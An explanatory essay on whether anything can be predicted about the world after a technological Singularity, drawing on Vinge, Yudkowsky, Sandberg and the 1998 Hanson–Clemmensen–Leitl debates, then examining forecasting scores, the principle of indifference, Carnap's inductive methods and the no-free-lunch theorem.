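# Can anything be predicted about the world after the Singularity?

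## What do people mean when they say the future after the Singularity cannot be predicted?

The technological Singularity is the supposed point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and human affairs change beyond recognition. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, though some also consider brain-computer interfaces or biological improvement of the human mind. For many who hold the idea, it includes the claim that people living before the Singularity cannot foresee the world after it. Some go further and hold that any forecast about that world is as good as any other. Whether that follows depends on what "cannot foresee" means. The writers who shaped the idea disagreed about this, and the best-known of them was not always consistent.

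### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word goes back to Stanislaw Ulam's recollection, in a tribute published in 1958, of a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs, as people know them, could not continue. Ulam gave no argument for this. A person could believe that the familiar order will end and still hold firm views about what will replace it.

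The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument doesn't rule out prediction, and he made predictions himself. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

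Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, attributed the limits of foresight to the creation of something smarter than people. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity*, reprints his account of how he came to this idea. On a panel in 1982, it struck him that things would be different very soon after a human-equivalent intelligence existed, and that the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He thought von Neumann had meant instead that progress itself would become too advanced to follow.

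Vinge first published this idea in a January 1983 column in *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Writing as a novelist, he complained that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

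Most later discussion starts from Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His closest analogy was the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

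Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still stood by those dates. As of October 2026, about four years of that window remain. Someone who takes out a thirty-year mortgage today already relies on assumptions about the world well after it ends.

The phrase that readers remember from the 1993 essay, the "opaque wall across the future", describes what writers of "hard" science fiction felt when their most careful extrapolations about technology ran into the unknowable. Vinge went on to describe the other side of the wall. Progress there would be much faster, and humanity might be extinct. If it wasn't, there would still be niches for automation of roughly human ability, and a strongly superhuman mind would probably consist of many competent parts. He also implied that some guesses are better than others, since he wrote that "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from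 thinking about minds that differ from ours in kind, and not merely about human minds sped up.

Vinge's wording varied, though. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and critics objected to such language in 1998. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described what comes after as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is a far weaker claim, because something can be less predictable and still partly known. A farmer knows a fair amount about next month's weather, even though it is less predictable than tomorrow's.

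### Black holes and broken equations

Popular accounts often explain the idea with the "event horizon" of a black hole, the boundary past which light cannot escape. Vinge's 1993 essay uses the image of a shock wave in a compressible flow, and mentions neither black holes nor horizons. He had used a black hole ten years earlier, in *Omni*, where he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". That image refers to the centre of the black hole; others added the horizon. The editor Stewart Brand, introducing the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), in the *Whole Earth Review*, wrote of a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable. Brand's chapter *The Singularity*, in a 1999 book, explained the astrophysics and applied it to Vinge's idea. By 2014 Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*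 was crediting Vinge with an analogy that included both the singularity and the horizon.

The two images support different conclusions. The physicist Stephen Hawking said, in a line that Brand quotes, that the laws of science and our ability to predict break down at the centre of a black hole. They still hold at the horizon, where general relativity describes what happens to an object that falls through, even though an observer who stays outside cannot watch it happen. So if one takes the physics seriously, the horizon metaphor supports only the claim that nobody can look ahead and check, which is true of every future.

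The mathematical meaning of "singularity" has caused trouble as well. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that it leads people to suppose that something must become infinite, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. (Vinge's 2005 slides make the same correction.) One of the growth models that Sandberg reviews shows what a singularity in an equation does and doesn't tell a forecaster. The economist Michael Kremer assumed that more people produce technology faster, and that better technology feeds more people. Put together, the assumptions make the growth of population *L* proportional to its own square:

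*L*′ = *cL*², which gives *L*(*t*) = *L*₀ / (1 − *cL*₀*t*)

where *L*₀ is the starting population and *c* a constant. Suppose growth starts at 1% a year, so that *cL*₀ is 0.01. The population doubles by year 50, reaches ten times its starting size by year 90 and a hundred times by year 99. In year 100 the formula divides by zero. For year 101 it yields minus one hundred times the starting population.

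We would still know something about the population in year 101. It can't be negative, and we can infer a good deal more from the fact that people need food and room. The equation may have been a decent description for decades until its assumptions stopped holding, which is how Sandberg thinks such models should be read. Vinge's remark about discarding our models needs the same care, because we can lose even a very good model and still keep much of what we knew.

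### Three schools, and the one at issue here

By the 2000s people were using "Singularity" for several theses. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The Accelerating Change school, whose main advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the future will bring faster change than the recent past did. Its strong form adds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive.

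The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, that technology will soon improve on them, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that is "absolutely unpredictable", because nobody can know what a smarter mind will do without being equally smart. A version of this argument also appears on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, with the caveat that it doesn't rule out every prediction.

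The Intelligence Explosion is I. J. Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counts himself a supporter. Minds produce technology, so technology that can produce better minds would create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises rapidly to far above human level before reaching any physical limit.

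Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. Under the strong Event Horizon thesis, no such forecast can be justified, because it would require predicting what a superhuman mind will do. Under the strong Intelligence Explosion thesis, the forecast will be wrong, because progress would depart from the old curve once fast machines, rather than human brains, were doing the research. These two theses also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell out how. If nothing can be predicted about minds smarter than ours, we can't predict that their intelligence will rise to the physical limits. A person can believe that superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best human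 minds at nearly every intellectual task) will arrive in a runaway process, or that nothing about it can be foreseen, but can't hold both beliefs in full strength.

The core claim of the Event Horizon school is also a forecast. "Stranger than most science fiction" rules out many futures, including any in which the world of 2100 is like today's but with better technology.

Sandberg's survey found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including a few that have little to do with the others, such as the moment when growth begins to slow. He identified three main groups: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and the prediction horizon. This section concerns the prediction horizon, which Sandberg defines as the idea that rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict "from our current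 limited knowledge and experience".

That definition differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways. First, under this definition, rapid change alone can make the future unpredictable, even without a superhuman mind, which brings it closer to von Neumann's thought than Vinge wanted to be. Second, it ties the impossibility of prediction to what people know at present, so the limit on prediction can move as they learn more.

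### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

A forecast, as the term is used here, assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, such as 70% that the incumbent wins the election and 30% that the challenger does. When the outcome is a quantity, such as next year's wheat harvest, the forecaster spreads the probability over a range of values. A flat prediction ("the incumbent will win") is the extreme case, in which one outcome gets all the probability.

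One election can't show whether 70% was a good forecast, but a long record can show whether the events a forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and how often events occur is called calibration. A calibrated forecast isn't always useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Still, calibration means a forecaster can be very unsure and be right about how unsure to be.

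Once forecasts are probabilities, "the future after the Singularity is unpredictable" could mean any of these:

1. The spread is wide. A sensible forecaster has to give real probability to very different worlds.
2. Forecasters have no skill. Their probabilities turn out no better than those of someone guessing at random.
3. All outcomes are equally likely.
4. Knowledge is impossible in principle. No evidence or reasoning available beforehand bears on what comes after.

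A girl born this week in a rich country could die on her first day or live past 110. Yet an actuary will easily predict her age at death better than someone who draws ages out of a hat, and life insurers make money from such predictions. She is far more likely to die in her eighties than at nine. Evidence can also narrow the range, for instance if she starts smoking at fifteen. So the spread is wide, but the other three claims are false.

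The actuary example shows that the enormous range of possible worlds after the Singularity doesn't prove that forecasts about them have no skill. It doesn't show that they have any, because the actuary has records of millions of earlier lives and nobody has a record of an earlier Singularity.

The remaining claims don't imply one another either. Someone who bets on a bent coin without knowing which way it leans will do no better than chance, even though one side is more likely to come up, so a lack of forecasting skill doesn't mean the outcomes are equally likely. Saying that all outcomes are equally likely is itself a quite definite forecast, and it needs support, such as the symmetry of a die. Anyone who thinks knowledge is impossible in principle has no such support, and so cannot claim that the odds are equal.

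Vinge's statements fall at different points on this list. "Less knowable than before" commits him only to a wider spread. "Completely unknowable" is the claim of impossibility, as is Yudkowsky's strong version of the Event Horizon. Sandberg's prediction horizon sounds similar but is a weaker claim, since it concerns only what people know now. The slogan that any forecast is as good as any other needs at least the second meaning, a complete lack of skill. That is a claim about how forecasters would perform, and the strangeness of the future is not enough to establish it.

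## Is every forecast about such a world as good as every other?

In July 1998 Dan Clemmensen came very close to saying that every forecast about such a world is as good as every other. He was writing in a thread titled *Re: The Singularity* on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would radically extend human abilities. He said that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out, and that he was therefore not very interested in what came after its arrival. Robin Hanson (1998), an economist on the list, replied that the claim about probabilities was clearly false if taken literally, and asked what Clemmensen meant.

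Clemmensen agreed that it was false. He could write down any probability between 0 and 1, but he couldn't defend one over another. To show why, he listed seven things a superintelligence might want and what it might do about each. If it wanted to become more intelligent as fast as possible, it might turn the matter of the solar system into a computer. If it decided that superintelligences were a bad thing, it might destroy itself and humanity. If it thought humanity was wonderful already, it might go into hiding and suppress any research that could produce a rival. He argued that nobody could list every physically possible future or find a rational method for weighing one against another, and that human ideas of motive and action might not apply.

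Hanson answered that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Clemmensen replied that he could look that up or ask an expert, whereas there are no experts on what superintelligences want. Both had a point, because one person's failure to think of a method neither proves that none exists nor gives any reason to believe that one does.

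### A forecast from 1898 and one from 1998

Hanson then asked a question that was easier to test, whether forecasts about 2098 that he might make in 1998 would be no more accurate, on average, than those his ancestor might have made in 1898. "Essentially, yes," Eugene Leitl answered. He said that if the Singularity had happened by 2098, one could safely exclude only what physical law forbids, and people knew too little to exclude much on that basis.

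Clemmensen thought his ally had gone slightly too far. Physics had improved since 1898, so people in 1998 could rule out more. The curve leading up to the Singularity had also been much harder to see in 1898, so Mark Twain and his contemporaries had an excuse, which people in 1998 lacked, for expecting human culture to last until 2098. Clemmensen offered these points as small concessions, but they are enough to answer Hanson's question. If a century of learning lets a forecaster rule out some futures and take others more seriously, the later forecast should be better.

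Hanson didn't think that a forecaster had to exclude anything for certain. It is enough to put more probability on what turns out to be the right answer. He proposed six quantities on which to compare himself with his ancestor, all concerning the ancestor's descendants in 2098:

1. how many human descendants there are
2. their median physical mass
3. their median age at death
4. the median number of immediate descendants that each of them has
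5. the median distance they live from the ancestor's home
6. their most common religion

Hanson claimed that any difference between the two sets of probabilities should mean that his own forecasts were better, assuming he was rational. He thought this would be true even if realising that more things were possible had made his probabilities more spread out than his ancestor's.

Leitl went through the list the next day and questioned nearly every word in it. He said the number of descendants could be anything from zero to an absurdly high figure, if "number", "human" and "individual" still meant something by then. He asked what death was. On physical mass, he said he had no idea how many persons would fit into a glass of water. He added that people would certainly be able to build molecular circuitry by 2098, then noticed that this was a forecast and took it back. At the end he admitted that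 he had been deliberately unconstructive and that he leaned towards more conservative scenarios, which means he didn't regard all scenarios as equally likely.

Leitl's worry about words is fair, since nobody can score a forecast of age at death if "death" no longer means anything. But a forecaster can assign some probability to "nobody dies" and some to "the question no longer makes sense". Hanson's ancestor would have given these answers almost no probability. Anyone who gave them more after reading Leitl's message had learned something about 2098 from it.

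Clemmensen accepted Hanson's argument but didn't find it very helpful. Twain, his example of a forecaster in 1898, would probably have spread his probability over human futures and ignored the rest. Clemmensen and Leitl thought it was essentially impossible to choose among the physically possible futures after superintelligence. That left them with a "uniform probability distribution", which gives every possibility the same probability and also requires a list of the possibilities. Their forecast might be better than Twain's, but Clemmensen didn't think it deserved much credit, and nothing Hanson had said helped refine it.

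He then asked whether Mark Twain's forecast would have been the better one if the superintelligence turned out to be a Twain fan and decided that his vision of the future was superior to all others. Clemmensen answered that the forecast would be correct, but not for the right reason. Asking more questions wouldn't reveal that Twain had been lucky, because such a superintelligence could make him right about all six of Hanson's quantities at once. So we have to judge forecasts about a single future partly by how well anyone could reasonably have expected them to do beforehand.

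### Do broader forecasts score better?

One common way to grade forecasts is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is zero, which requires a probability of 1. Lower probabilities give negative scores, down to minus infinity for a probability of zero. So if Twain gave a world run by a superintelligence a probability of zero, and that is the world we get, anyone who gave it even a tiny chance scores better than he does.

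To test Hanson's claim about broader distributions, take his third quantity, age at death, and divide the possible answers into ten bins. One bin can be for the case in which the question makes no sense. A confident forecaster puts 0.9 on a favoured bin, a moderate one puts 0.5 on the same bin, and each divides the rest equally among the other nine. A third forecaster, the flat one, puts 0.1 on every bin. With natural logarithms, they score as follows:

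| Forecaster | Probability on the favoured bin | Probability on each other bin | Score if the truth is in the favoured bin | Score if it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9 | 0.011 | −0.11 | −4.50 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.056 | −0.69 | −2.89 |
| Flat | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

When the truth is in the favoured bin, the moderate forecaster does worse than the confident one by 0.59. When it is elsewhere, she does better by 1.61. She therefore comes out ahead on average only if the truth lies outside the favoured bin more often than

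0.59 / (0.59 + 1.61) ≈ 27%

of the time. The same calculation shows that the flat forecaster beats the moderate one only if the truth lies outside the favoured bin more than about 73% of the time.

So a broader forecast does better only when the narrower forecaster is wrong often enough, which can be well under half the time because confident misses are penalized so heavily. Hanson's claim therefore holds if a confident forecaster in 1898 would be wrong about 2098 more than about a quarter of the time, a condition that anyone who takes the Singularity seriously should accept.

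Hanson's remark that *any* difference between the forecasts favours him is harder to defend, because all forecasters expect to outscore their rivals when they calculate with their own probabilities. The moderate forecaster expects to score −1.79 on average and expects the confident one to score −2.30, while the confident forecaster expects −0.54 for himself and −0.91 for her. Hanson's real advantage over his ancestor was that he could know nearly everything relevant that people knew in 1898, plus what they had learned in the following century.

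The arithmetic counts even more strongly against the idea that all forecasts are equally good. Someone who thinks the ten bins are equally likely expects the truth to fall outside the confident forecaster's favoured bin 90% of the time. She must then expect that forecaster to average −4.06, against −2.30 for her own flat forecast. Her view supports at most the claim that nobody should expect to beat the flat forecast.

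Clemmensen was really defending the claim that every forecast about a world after the Singularity is as good as every other. Hanson's comparison with 1898 doesn't refute this, because he might easily beat his ancestor and still do no better than someone who gives every bin the same probability. Leitl seems to have meant something like this when he granted that Hanson was more likely to give the right answer a higher probability, and added "much good this will do you".

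### Hanson's four replies

On 20 July Hanson complained that his opponents seemed to be rejecting any inquiry into what came after the Singularity. When he asked them to clarify, they wanted textbooks with formulas derived from first principles. He offered a paper of his own with mathematical predictions about one aspect of behaviour after the Singularity. Clemmensen thought it well reasoned, but objected that it assumed there would be more than one superintelligence and that they would want to expand. He suggested that any superintelligence that looked into its own mind might conclude that all superintelligences would want to merge.

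Hanson's first general reply was that people know a vast amount that they can't derive from first principles, so a lack of equations doesn't show that they know nothing. Clemmensen thought it dangerous to relax the standard, because people's supposed knowledge and insight had also produced Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology. That is a good reason to check informal knowledge, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is worthless.

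Hanson also argued that even if people know nothing about such a world today, they might still learn something if they tried. Leitl replied that most past predictions now look ludicrous, and that people at the time couldn't tell which tiny minority would prove more or less accurate. Unlike most claims in the exchange, this one can be checked against the record. If it is true, it is a problem for all long-range forecasting, whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives.

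The third reply was that knowledge isn't confined to particular years, so the best experts in banking already know things relevant to banking after the Singularity, and people who understand art know things relevant to the art of that time. Leitl objected that this knowledge would be worthless if there was no banking or art by then. Clemmensen doubted that a lone superintelligence would have any use for banks, and saw no reason to assume that humans could understand its art.

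They were right that a banker's knowledge helps only in futures with something like banking. But if those futures have a 20% chance, that knowledge helps with that 20%. Leitl also said that if anyone was worth listening to, it would be biologists who study food webs or researchers who simulate artificial life, though he thought even their forecasts were totally unreliable. It's hard to see why he would prefer them to bankers if nothing known today helps predict which future we get.

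Finally, Hanson argued that knowledge about such a broad subject accumulates gradually. People in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had, and would probably know more still in ten years, so there is no point beyond which they know nothing. Clemmensen answered that the only relevant thing they had learned since 1898 was that a singularity was likely. If so, that was very important, because anyone who believed it would have to revise all six of their answers. Still, Hanson's argument proves less than he wanted, because knowledge can decrease gradually as people look further ahead and still be close to nothing by 2098, at least for some of his six quantities.

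Leitl also thought it mistaken and even dangerous to assume that people could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because it gave them a "mirage" of being able to plan sensibly. He preferred to plan for a shrinking window of predictability. The danger is real, since a planner with a detailed scenario can easily feel more in control than he is. But this is the same mistake the confident forecaster makes in the ten-bin example, and he can correct it by lowering his 0.9. Leitl's own approach also relies on a forecast, because he had to estimate how quickly the window was shrinking.

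Two days later Leitl described the Singularity as a prediction horizon. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out either. He thought Vinge was worried instead about being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. Science-fiction writers are often wrong about the future, but they are in trouble only when they can't think of one to write about. Sullivan could imagine plenty of possibilities and thought one of them might come close to the truth, though nobody would know in advance which. That still leaves Clemmensen's problem of how to weigh them.

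### The symposium on Vinge's claim

That autumn, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. In Vinge's experience, people mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, but these critics objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

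The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and prediction to mean giving some possible futures higher probabilities than others. For example, nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, even if those predictions might be much less reliable than before. People could at least try to rule out some possibilities, for instance with the laws of physics. He was less sure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions.

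Nielsen's definition is useful but easy to meet, because anyone can write down unequal probabilities. Clemmensen had asked for grounds. Voters in 1996 had polls, and we would need to find comparable grounds for forecasts about a world after the Singularity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued about this a year earlier with Clemmensen, who had defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) replied that the Singularity would then depend on the observer. If he found one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no Singularity would occur for him, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon", partly so that people would be less likely to use it as an excuse to close their minds.

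At the symposium, Bostrom made a more practical objection to the idea that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity. If that were true, he argued, there would be no point in trying to make that world a good one, because we couldn't tell how anything we do now would affect it.

Bostrom's objection doesn't prove the claim false, because the future might really be impossible to steer. But it does show that anyone who believes the claim has to give up trying to steer the future, and Clemmensen hadn't. In the 1997 exchange he had urged people to bring about the Singularity before anyone could design "evil goo", by which he presumably meant destructive self-replicating machines. Perhaps he thought any unknown future was better than that one. Yet his 1998 list included a superintelligence that destroys humanity. To recommend the Singularity as safer, he would have to say that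 this outcome was less likely than destruction by goo, and he had denied that anyone could defend such a probability.

In his comment, Hanson accepted that a wider variety of minds might make the future somewhat harder to see. But he thought the view would fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities", as it usually does, rather than stop at a sharp horizon. He also pointed out that Vinge had used today's concepts of mind to work out how different future minds might be, and so had already learned something from them about the world after the Singularity. Hanson's main complaint was that the word "unknowable" had stopped many smart people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans even rebuked those who tried. He asked Vinge to disavow the word and rebuke the fans.

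### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge reduced his position to what he called the mild form of his claim, which he still thought very credible. It held that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that this would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

He wrote that his intuition still supported the strong form, although he had no decisive argument against Hanson. But over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but draw on extraordinarily good intuition from the processes beneath it. As for rebuking his fans, he said only that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that speculating would be a matter of life and death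 if the transition was gradual. But speculation can save lives only if some guesses are better than others, which the strong form denies.

On 7 September Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and moved the dispute to timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, we would find their world very hard to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades and bring a comparable change within a few years, and Hanson wanted to hear the argument for that.

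*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) includes Vinge's message of 16 September, in which he repeated his two statements and said that they left the form of the post-human world entirely open. He had several conflicting scenarios and thought some were more likely than others. He ranked a very fast takeoff first, followed by a future with no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. These forecasts are about whether and how the Singularity arrives, so even someone who held the strong view could make them.

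Hanson replied the same day with "Uncle", which Americans say to concede a fight. He was giving up on a focused discussion, but not on his argument. He now thought Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

On 19 September Vinge explained why he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He agreed that someone who became superhuman might properly see the event as a horizon. But "horizon" suggested the kind of technological change people had adapted to before, and he expected this one to be much larger, perhaps like the change from an embryo to a child. You could call the child an enhanced embryo, but "horizon" didn't seem to him to fit so great a change. His comparison is mainly about whether the same individual survives the change. It has little bearing on whether someone can predict the result, because a doctor who examines a healthy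 human embryo can say a good deal about the child it is likely to become.

Vinge kept the word that Hanson had objected to. In a later talk, which Brand summarised under the title *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that what came after it would be "unknowable".

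## Does knowing nothing make all outcomes equally likely?

Clemmensen saw no reason to prefer one physically possible future to another, so he gave them all the same probability. This seems modest, and some very good mathematicians have defended it. It applies the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probability when one has no reason to choose between them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, but Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry*, follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in tracing it to a note that Leibniz wrote in 1678.

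Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that probability depends partly on what we know and partly on what we don't. In an 1814 essay quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, he imagined someone who knows that exactly one of several events must happen and has no reason to expect any of them more than the others. With three events, that person can still say that a given one will probably not happen, because two of the three equally possible cases exclude it. Keynes added that unequal probabilities need a positive reason. If a prize is in one of two identical boxes, someone who gives the left box a 60% chance is treating the box's position as evidence.

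The modern version is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in the 1950s. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the rule is to choose the most spread-out set that fits what you know. This lets a forecaster use her knowledge without assuming more than she knows. If you know only that a die has six faces, each face gets a probability of one sixth. If you also learn that its long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives about 35% to a six and 5% to a one.

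The principle of indifference has also produced an accurate prediction. The Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor will touch one of a set of parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If every position and angle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. Van Fraassen reports that people have tried this several times, with results very close to Buffon's figure.

But van Fraassen also points to an ambiguity between *having* no reason to expect one outcome more than another and there *being* no reason. Suppose someone holds the needle parallel to the lines, midway between two of them, and lets it fall an inch. It will almost never touch a line, but an onlooker who doesn't know about the trick would still give it a 32% chance of touching one. His ignorance is the same in both cases, so Buffon's prediction came true because of how carelessly dropped needles fall, not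 because of ignorance.

### Dividing up the possibilities

A forecaster needs a list of possibilities before giving each one the same probability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, recalls a news story in which an interviewer asked a man about his chances of winning a new Australian lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, "either I win or I don't." He was applying the principle of indifference to two outcomes, winning and not winning. Yudkowsky would apply it to the possible combinations of balls. A lottery that draws six numbers from 45 has about eight million combinations, and only one wins.

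Keynes illustrated the problem with a book whose cover nobody has seen. If we have no reason to think the cover is red rather than not red, we give red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to green and 1/2 to blue, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. Keynes proposed applying the principle of indifference only to alternatives that can't be divided further. That allows a single combination of lottery balls but rules out "not red", which includes blue, green and every other color.

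The remedy helps little with quantities that vary continuously, since any range of values contains smaller ranges. In van Fraassen's example, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the chance that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the chance is 1/2. A 1 cm edge gives a face of 1 square cm, and the largest face is 4 square cm, so if all face areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If all volumes up to 8 cubic cm are equally likely, the chance is 1/8. Length, area and volume describe the same cubes, and a person who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of these measures.

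Somebody designed this factory, probably with a particular edge length or volume in mind, and that might well settle which description to use. But this reasoning relies on knowledge about factories, so it doesn't help when we know nothing.

The lottery player's reasoning gives different chances of surviving the Singularity depending on how we divide the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are that humanity survives or doesn't, survival gets 50%. But survival could mean that people stay in charge, that machines rule over them, or that people merge with the machines. If we count those three separately and extinction once, survival gets 75%. If we instead count survival once and divide extinction by cause, into war, disease and deliberate killing by machines, survival gets 25%.

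The problem is worse for questions about dates. Suppose someone who knows nothing about humanity's future gives it a 50% chance of lasting until 2100, because it either will or it won't, and a 50% chance of lasting until 2200 for the same reason. Humanity can't reach 2200 without first reaching 2100, so this person must be certain that if humanity reaches 2100, it will last another hundred years, despite having no basis for that certainty.

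There is a version of the cube factory here too. Suppose the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same every year, and that we consider every value of *r* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving a century is then the average of (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ over all those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ d*r* = 1/101

Our chance of surviving the century is about 1% if we treat every possible yearly risk as equally likely, but 50% if we treat every possible chance of surviving the whole century as equally likely. I don't know anyone who would defend the 1%, but someone who relies on ignorance alone can't reject it.

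### Equal weight on every history

A defender of indifference could reply that all these descriptions are too coarse. "Humanity survives" and "humanity dies out" each cover a vast number of different histories. If we described each possible history completely, none could be divided further, so Keynes's condition would be met and we could give every history the same probability.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered two ways to treat outcomes as equally likely. Suppose a world's whole history consists of three coin tosses, so that there are eight possible histories. The first method gives each history equal weight. The second gives equal weight to each possible number of heads, then divides that weight equally among the histories with that number.

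| Number of heads | Sequences | Probability of each if sequences are equally likely | Probability of each if numbers of heads are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | HHH | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | TTT | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two tosses come up heads. Only HHH and HHT are still possible. If all sequences started out equally likely, these two still are, so the chance of a third head is 1/2, exactly what it was before anyone tossed the coin. With equal weight on the number of heads, the chance is

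(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

so two heads have made a third more likely.

After *n* heads in a row, the forecaster who puts equal weight on each possible number of heads gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten heads. The forecaster who puts equal weight on each possible sequence still says 1/2 after a million heads. That is the right answer for someone who knows the coin is fair, but this forecaster was supposed to know nothing about the coin. Carnap wrote that weighting sequences equally amounts to the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

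Her forecasts are also specific. Before a hundred tosses, she is about 96% sure that between 40 and 60 of them will be heads, because most sequences fall in that range. Someone who treats every number of heads from 0 to 100 as equally likely gives that range only 21%. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who says that people who start by treating all sequences as equally likely are strongly biased, since they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

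Carnap preferred the method that learns, but he couldn't derive it from indifference, which both methods obey. He later described a whole continuum of them. For a coin that has come up heads *h* times in *n* tosses, the probability of another head is

(*h* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ)

where λ is a number from zero upwards that sets how slowly the forecaster learns. After two heads in two tosses, the formula gives 1 if λ is 0, and 3/4 if λ is 2. As λ grows without limit it approaches 1/2, which is the method that never learns. Carnap thought that choosing λ was a practical decision, and that a scientist could change it as he might change a saw or a car.

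### No free lunch

All predictors are equally good in an exact sense. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two procedures, A and B, that make predictions from past data, there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible situations in which A can expect fewer errors than B as the other way round. People now call this the no-free-lunch theorem.

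Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and guesses beforehand each time whether it will be tasty. Each bowl is either tasty or nasty, so there are eight possible histories. If he always guesses "tasty", he is right three times in one history, twice in three, once in three, and never in one. The tally is the same if he begins with "tasty" and then always guesses the same as yesterday's result, or always the opposite. It is the same for all 128 possible guessing rules, because on any morning, whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining histories continue with a tasty bowl and half with a nasty one.

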